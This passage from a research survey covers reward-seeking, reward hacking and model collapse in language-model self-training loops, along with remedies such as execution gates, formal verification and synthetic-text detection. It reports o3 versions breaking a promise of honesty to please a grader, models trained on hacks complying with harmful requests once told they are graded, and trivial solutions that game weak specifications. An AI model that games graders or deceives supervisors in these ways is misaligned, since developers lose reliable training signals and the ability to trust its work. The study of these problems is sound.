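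They then tested intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish it only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model did so.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
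| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences in each case, so the late version usually broke its promise when the leadership favored honesty. Its reasoning often made this choice explicit.

In the coding-style tests, the preference for the grader grew during training on average across 14 evaluations, while comparisons between other parties, such as users and European law, changed relatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions simply responded more strongly to any invented document.

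The results may not apply to released models, which also receive safety training. A low score does not always mean that a model ignores its grader, because some models recognise such tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user preferred.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce measurable reward-seeking, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

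### Why training spreads traits that nobody rewards

A reward can make a trait more common without targeting it, if the trait tends to occur in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an answer. The average level T of the trait then changes by

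$$T_{t+1}-T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

The same equation describes filtering. In the example of the cheating coder, 46% of all solutions pass, so ω is 1/0.46, or about 2.17, for those solutions and zero for the rest. The covariance between ω and cheating is 0.117, so filtering raises the share of cheats from 10% to about 22%. The share rises even though the filter selects only on whether a solution passes, because cheats pass more often than other solutions.

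Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The change closely matched the equation's estimates.

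For a model that is bad at arithmetic, following suggestions that are often right is a sensible way to earn reward, so a stronger model might not learn the habit as easily. But a proposer whose questions often hinted at the answer could teach a solver the same habit. The solver's training scores would rise, and its answers would pass the verifier.

Reward-seeking could spread because it works on many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

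To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each rewarded use of a strategy raises its weight by 10%, that training lasts 100 steps, and that reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of a habit suited to one kind of task. With one kind of task, both strategies receive 100 increases, so reward-seeking stays at a thousandth of the habit's weight. With ten kinds of task, each specialised habit receives ten increases, while reward-seeking still receives 100 because it works on all of them. It ends up with about five times the weight of any one habit.

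The essay *Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis in a toy model. In the model, enough variety in the training tasks could make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a roughly straight line separated the cases where reward-seeking became dominant from those where it did not.

Both calculations depend on how well specialised habits transfer. If a habit of careful checking learned on one kind of task also helps with the other nine, it gains from variety too. Solvers in the R-Zero self-play experiments stalled partly because the proposer's questions were too alike. If the prediction is right, though, more varied questions could also favour a general strategy of pleasing the grader.

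### Training on hacks

Fine-tuning on one kind of hack can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues ran their test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and on a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. A later model that learns from hacked solutions may therefore learn a more general tendency to follow the grader, as well as the particular hacks.

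Højmark and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training as evidence that training on overt hacks can increase misbehaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. *Inoculation prompting* partly remedies this. The training prompt asks for or permits the hack, so the model has less reason to treat hacking as disobedience, but undesirable behaviour can still spread to other situations.

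How far bad behavior spreads seems to depend on the context in which the model learned it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, where many tasks were badly formed or impossible. The resulting model hacked and cheated on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on tests that did not involve hacking or grading.

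This separation broke down when grading was part of the situation. The model normally refused harmful requests, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that its answer would be graded, in an environment where the grader was clearly visible. A safety test that didn't mention grading would have missed the problem.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may have had an innocent reason for its hacks, which was to pass its training. In Evans and colleagues' work, training on insecure code did not have the same broad effect when the user wanted the code for a computer security class. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is speculative, and the two experiments used different models and training methods.

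The context in which a model produces training data could then matter as much as the model's general behaviour. A model like Qi and colleagues' might answer ordinary requests honestly but cheat when it writes solutions for an automated grader. Developers generate much of their reasoning data by having models write solutions for such graders.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every hack from the data may not remove the tendency to hack. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to the trait. Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* summarises the best-known experiment, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The researchers instructed one model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers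 became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

Traits also passed through computer code and written mathematical reasoning, two of the most common kinds of synthetic training data. Transfer generally required the two models to start from the same parameters, or from base models that behaved alike.

A small calculation shows why a shared origin could matter. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Training the first model to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises a + b to 1. A second model starts with the same two parameters at zero and learns to match the first one's numbers. Gradient descent changes both parameters equally until a + b = 1, so a ends at 0.5, and the second model acquires half of the first one's preference for owls by training only on numbers.

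If the second model has a different internal structure, its numbers might depend on b alone. It can then match the first model's numbers perfectly by raising b, without changing its preference for owls.

The same argument works for any number of parameters if the changes are small. Let Δ_T be the change in the first model's parameters, and let the matrix J describe how small parameter changes affect the outputs that the second model copies. One small step of training to match those outputs, with squared error as the loss and step size η, changes the second model by Δ_S = η JᵀJΔ_T. The two changes are related by

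$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Under this approximation, copying never moves the second model away from the first, whatever kind of output it copies. If the outputs reflect the first model's change at all, the second model moves part of the way towards the first. The derivation assumes that both models start from the same parameters, because otherwise J differs between them. It doesn't show how large the effect is after a full training run.

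A filter that checks each example can't prevent this kind of inheritance, because no single example is faulty. Suppose a developer samples solutions from a model that tends to hack, removes every hack with a perfect detector, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. The new model could still pick up some of the tendency from the remaining solutions. The owl experiment does not show how strongly a tendency to hack would pass through such data, but self-training loops often meet the condition that the models share an origin, because each new model starts from the same base.

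Generating the data with an unrelated model should largely avoid this route. But any model can still learn visible hacks by imitation, and it can also pick up recognisable habits of style, which passed between different model families in the experiments on judges that favour their own students.

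## Experiments that change the filter, the verifier or the data source

Self-play systems usually differ in several respects at once, so comparing them rarely shows which part keeps a loop stable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the rewards and the data gate separately. Its experiments started from Absolute Zero's coding loop, using Qwen3-4B-Base and only the task of predicting a program's output.

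### Varying the gate and the rewards

The gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it to the training pool only if both runs finish and print the same output. With the gate off, anything in the right format enters the pool.

The solver earns one of two rewards. The true-output reward is 1 if the prediction matches what Python printed and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency reward is the share of the solver's 16 sampled answers that match the answer being scored. If 12 of the 16 are "7", each of those 12 earns 0.75, whatever the program prints. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight further attempts. To measure success, the loop compares these attempts either with Python's output or with the output the proposer predicted for its program.

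Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a small artificial language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one value, and the model has no patterns from pretraining to rely on. The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks.

| Reference for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
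| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

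In Python, the gate determined the outcome under every reward. It worked even when neither role's reward used the true output and the only outside information was whether a program ran and gave a repeatable result. The model's most common answer to a clean program is probably right often enough for sharpening to help. The base model, which starts at 0.14, may also have gained a good deal by learning the answer format.

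The gate may only delay collapse rather than prevent it. These runs lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable run on majority votes failed only after about 1,000.

### Two routes to collapse

Training can collapse when the solver's answers agree but are wrong. Without the gate, the self-consistency reward exceeded the solver's true accuracy by almost 1 within about 200 steps, so nearly all of the 16 answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Accuracy also fell well below its starting point in the small language, so Python's peculiarities cannot be the only cause.

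The other route is ambiguous programs. A Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time, so a sensible prediction can receive no reward. This can't happen in the small language, where the solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. With 150 test questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the 0.58 in one of these ungated runs is hard to distinguish from the 0.60 to 0.63 of the gated runs.

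Ambiguity does not fully explain the Python results. A reward unrelated to the answers should leave a model roughly where it started, not push it from 0.14 to below 0.01. The solver may have learned something harmful from the broken tasks, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

Pu and colleagues also found that, without the gate, a proposer with access to the true output made a self-consistent solver collapse faster in Python. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily, and the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether those answers are correct. The reward formula may be another reason, because a proposer judged by true outputs gets the highest reward when every attempt is wrong. It is therefore rewarded for tasks on which the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer. In the small language, however, the solver's final score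 was higher with the better-informed proposer (0.38) than with the other (0.18).

### Leaks in the gate

In a further test, the gate admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed its check, and neither role's reward used true outputs. When the gate admitted 5% of failing programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 when the gate admitted 20% and 0.004 when it admitted 40%.

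A developer who tracked only a broader average over several kinds of coding task would have missed even this loss in the skill that the loop was training. With the 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. It fell below the starting value only with a 70% leak.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many bad programs the proposer writes. If nine in ten programs fail the check and 5% of those leak through, 31% of the admitted programs are bad. Pu and colleagues suggest that a loop tolerates fewer errors than training on fixed tasks because bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next.

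They also trained one model behind a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. At step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict gate. This is odd, because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Results may therefore vary a lot between single runs, and the exact leak rate at which training fails is uncertain.

The strict gate kept training stable, but learning was fast only for about the first 160 steps. It then slowed while the solver reused old problems, and stopped at around step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, mainly because few were both new and suitably difficult.

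All of these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of task, predicting what a program returns. Larger models may behave differently. For a question in plain English, no interpreter can confirm that there is exactly one answer, so a gate has to use weaker evidence. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) calls a filter *gameable* if an easy change to an output raises its score without changing how it behaves on the task. A rule against short programs is gameable because unused lines make a program longer. A check that runs the program is much harder to game this way.

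### Self-play with verified programs

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the check on answers instead. Its loop uses Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of which inputs a program must handle and what must be true of its output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification would require that the output is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The solver writes the program and any hints the proof needs.

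Verus accepts a program only if it can prove that the specification holds for every permitted input. It is *sound*, meaning that every accepted program meets its specification, but not complete, because it also rejects correct programs when it can't find a proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver on accepted solutions and did not penalise rejected ones.

The proposer's parameters stayed fixed. In each round, the proposer received 12 earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how many of the solver's ten attempts succeeded, and wrote new ones at a requested difficulty. The solver was a 3-billion-parameter model, and the loop began with 274 specifications. The table shows how often a single attempt passed Verus on the starting problems and on two other sets.

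| Version | Starting problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the starting problems only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full self-play | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Training on unverified solutions too | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Same examples in every proposer prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |

Without verification, the extra problems gave no benefit. Varied examples mattered more than difficulty labels on two of the three sets, probably because the labels gave the proposer only loose control over difficulty. The solver's average pass rate was 55% on problems the proposer intended to be easy and 36% on those it intended to be hard.

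Spreading 1,000 new problems over five rounds instead of one also helped, raising the score on the starting set to 42.3% rather than 21.0%. But increasing the number of problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 did not improve transfer to HumanEval, which stayed at about 14%.

The loop also had a gate that rejected malformed specifications, and only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. Removing the gate roughly doubled the computation used for attempts but did not affect the solver's training, because no program can pass Verus with a malformed specification. In Pu and colleagues' Python loop, however, the solver could earn reward on broken tasks. The effect of a gate on training therefore depends on whether the solver can earn reward on the tasks the gate would reject.

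Checking solutions can matter less when a stronger model writes them. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on a teacher model's records of command-line work with and without the records that failed verification. On the simpler tasks, dropping the failures raised the score only from 56.0 to 56.4. On harder tasks, where about half the records failed, dropping them raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4, but even that gain is about the size of the reported spread.

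### What a sound checker misses

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not describe the intended task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems translated into Dafny, another language for verified programs. The average reward on unseen problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. These figures are not quite pass rates, because the reward was 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification.

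Some of the successes were trivial solutions that the verifier correctly accepted because they met the specification. In a problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

Tan examined only five logged problems in detail, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from such tricks. To remove weak tasks from a wider collection of 2,334, Tan had another model rate how difficult each task was, how faithfully its specification described it and how much of the answer the specification gave away. This left 1,149 tasks. On these tasks, the reward for unseen problems peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The new tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the lower scores don't show how much hacking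 had raised the earlier ones. The model's pass rate reached 31.1% when it could read the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts.

People or translation programs produced Tan's specifications before training began. A model that writes its own specifications can cause the same problem, deliberately or by accident. For example, if a specification requires an input to be both positive and negative, every program counts as correct because no input can meet that requirement. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a method that trains models to write specifications and gives zero reward to empty ones. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes verification can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails.

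Wilf and colleagues' gate checks that a specification is well formed, so an empty specification can pass. Their proposer received no training reward, which gave it less incentive to exploit this, and the gains on problems the proposer had not written show that many of its specifications were useful. A specification can also be correct and hard to satisfy but still useless, like the long "or" statements that Bailey and colleagues' guide was designed to penalise.

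### Questions drawn from documents

Formal specifications don't exist for most subjects. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used documents as its source of outside information instead. A model acting as the proposer reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The same model, acting as the solver, then has to answer without seeing the passage. The corpus contained 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects.

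If v is the variance of the solver's results, scored as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the proposer earns

$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

The variance is p(1 − p) when a share p of the attempts are correct. With eight attempts, four correct answers give the full reward, two give 0.82, one gives 0.37 and none gives 0.04. This reward depends on how often the solver's answers match an answer from a document, whereas R-Zero's depends on how often they match each other.

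The table shows average scores on 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. OctoThinker is a family of models built on Llama.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger fixed proposer | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 45.6% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
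| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 32.4% |

Removing the documents lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 43.9% to 40.7%. The model scored higher on mathematics when it had only mathematical documents (53.4%, compared with 44.4% with only general ones) and higher on general reasoning when it had only general documents (37.0%, compared with 29.8% with only mathematical ones).

The proposer's reward also mattered. Keeping the documents but switching to Absolute Zero's proposer reward lowered the average from 44.9% to 40.7%, slightly more than removing the documents did. Switching to R-Zero's reward lowered it to 43.6%.

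Six of SPICE's eight scores on the AIME competitions, each an average over 32 runs, match a comparison model's score to the first decimal place. That many matches would be unlikely by chance, so the results need replication.

*CasePlay* (2026), a study in medicine, offers some support for using documents. R-Zero ended slightly below its starting model, while a method that wrote questions from patients' case reports did better than SPICE. However, using documents did not guarantee varied questions. When the proposer did not have to base each question on a particular point in the case, 64.5% of its questions were about diagnosis, and accuracy fell by 3 points.

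A question based on a document may be unanswerable, or easy enough to answer without the document. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a filter for removing such questions. A model answers each question with and without the document, and a judge scores both answers against a list of points. The question passes if the model earns at least 60% of the points with the document and at most 30% without it, and if the two scores differ by at least 40 percentage points. About a third of the questions failed on the first attempt. The filter works on ordinary text, but the judge's mistakes can cause it to pass or reject the wrong questions.

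### Keeping synthetic text out

Documents add outside information only if they don't just repeat what models wrote. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether a detector can prevent collapse during repeated retraining when nobody knows which texts are synthetic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on Wikipedia text over ten generations.

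The study began with loops in which models wrote every continuation, and compared decoding methods (ways of choosing each next word). Shumailov and colleagues' OPT-125M experiment, which used beam search, lacked this control.

| Perplexity on real text | First generation | Tenth, beam search | Tenth, plain random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 29.3 | 78.1 | 58.6 |
| SmolLM2 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 14.8 |

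Beam search therefore causes much of the decline. With plain sampling, the newer model hardly got worse, though GPT-2 still did.

In the main experiment, each generation's pool also contained human text. The training program drew texts with weights proportional to (1 − q)^b, where q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a text is synthetic, and a larger b favours likely human text more strongly. This avoids a strict cut-off. Compared with training on the whole pool, this weighting lowered the final perplexity by 1.5% to 26%, depending on the model, the sampling method and the mix of data.

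With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, Drayson and colleagues' method beat a perfect filter that kept only the human text. They conclude that some synthetic text was useful, which may be true. But their method also sampled about three times as many training examples as the perfect filter kept, and extra training alone can lower a small model's perplexity.

The detector classified 94.8% of texts correctly when they resembled its training data, and 86.1% when the subjects and the generating model were new. If it mislabels 14% of human texts and 14% of synthetic texts, and a developer discards everything it flags as synthetic, a corpus that was half synthetic will end up 14% synthetic, and one that was 90% synthetic will end up 59% synthetic. The filter will also discard 14% of the human text. If the detector tends to mistake unusual human writing for synthetic text, filtering will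 remove some of the rare examples in the tails of the distribution that it is supposed to preserve.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections of text before training. They measure the variety of words, how quickly rare word sequences tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about a text's predictability. If f is the list of these three measurements, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in text known to be human, the score is

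$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

In tests on four text generators, a random synthetic document scored higher than a random human one 81% to 97% of the time. The researchers set a target false-positive rate of 5% on clean texts, but a threshold estimated from 15 documents wrongly flagged up to 21%. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of 100 documents brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7%. The researchers do not report how much synthetic text the corrected threshold misses.

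These tests used only 12 human and 12 synthetic documents for each generator and involved no repeated retraining. The contaminated text did not harm the model trained on it, so filtering had no loss to repair. Discarding three quarters of the collection made the model forget facts, because the filter had begun to remove real content. The three language models would need between 3,700 and 7,000 hours to screen a billion tokens on a single processor core without batching.

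A *watermark* is a signal built into a model's output to make it easier to detect. In a common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. For example, a detector might be set to wrongly flag about one human passage in 30,000. If 60% of the model's words come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in human text, the detector will catch only about 12% of the model's 200-word passages but 99% of its 1,000-word ones. The detector can't catch text from a model that has no watermark, and rewording weakens the signal.

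Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, describe an image watermark that carries over to the output of a second model trained on the marked images. A developer could therefore recognise images that descend from marked ones. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that text watermarks changed the truthfulness, safety and helpfulness of seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. That finding bears on the theory in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026), which derives conditions under which an imperfect watermark detector helps repeated retraining but assumes that the watermark leaves the text essentially unchanged.

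A developer who records which model generated each synthetic document can later select data without detection errors, provided these provenance records are complete. The perfect filter in Drayson and colleagues' experiment corresponds to this case. Web pages rarely come with such records, but for text archived before ChatGPT's release, the archive date is enough.

### Remedies compared

The table lists the main remedies and the strongest test of each. The tests use different models and measures, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.

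| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost or limit | Strongest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping real data in the pool | Rising error over generations | More computation; old data becomes outdated | Gerstgrasser and colleagues: perplexity of 5.7 instead of 10.9 in the fourth generation |
| Plain random sampling | Loss of unlikely words and phrases | Less polished text; does not protect every model | Drayson and colleagues: perplexity of 14.8 instead of 88.9 for SmolLM2 |
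| Weighting data by a detector | Unlabelled synthetic text | Errors on new generators; loss of some human text | Drayson and colleagues: final perplexity 1.5% to 26% lower |
| Watermarks | Unlabelled synthetic text | Possible harm to the model's behaviour; no effect on unmarked models | Kerner and colleagues: the mark passed to a second image model |
| Gate that runs each program | Agreement on wrong answers; ambiguous tasks | Needs tasks that a program can run; new problems still run out | Pu and colleagues: accuracy of at least 0.67 instead of below 0.01 |
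| Formal verification | Wrong solutions in the training data | Needs formal specifications; rejects some correct programs | Wilf and colleagues: 65.6% instead of 31.8% on the starting problems |
| Filtering weak specifications | Proofs that do not solve the intended task | Removed half the tasks; relies on a model's ratings | Tan: harder to earn reward, but no clean measure of the hacking removed |
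| Questions based on documents | Lack of outside information | Needs good documents; the model can misread them | Liu and colleagues: 43.9% instead of 40.7% |
| Frozen guide | Useless problems | People must first notice the flaws | Bailey and colleagues: fitted limit of 67.1% instead of 65.5% |
| Comparing problems by their solutions | Hidden repetition | Extra models; decline after round 8 in longer runs | Li and colleagues: 52.6% instead of R-Zero's 42.9% after five rounds |
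| Stopping rule | Decline in long runs | Ends training without fixing the cause | Wang, Li and colleagues: 46.3% instead of 39.0% |
| Retraining the judge | Exploitation of an outdated judge | Needs some outside data to keep it accurate | Sun and colleagues: less hacking, and further gains with a little real data |
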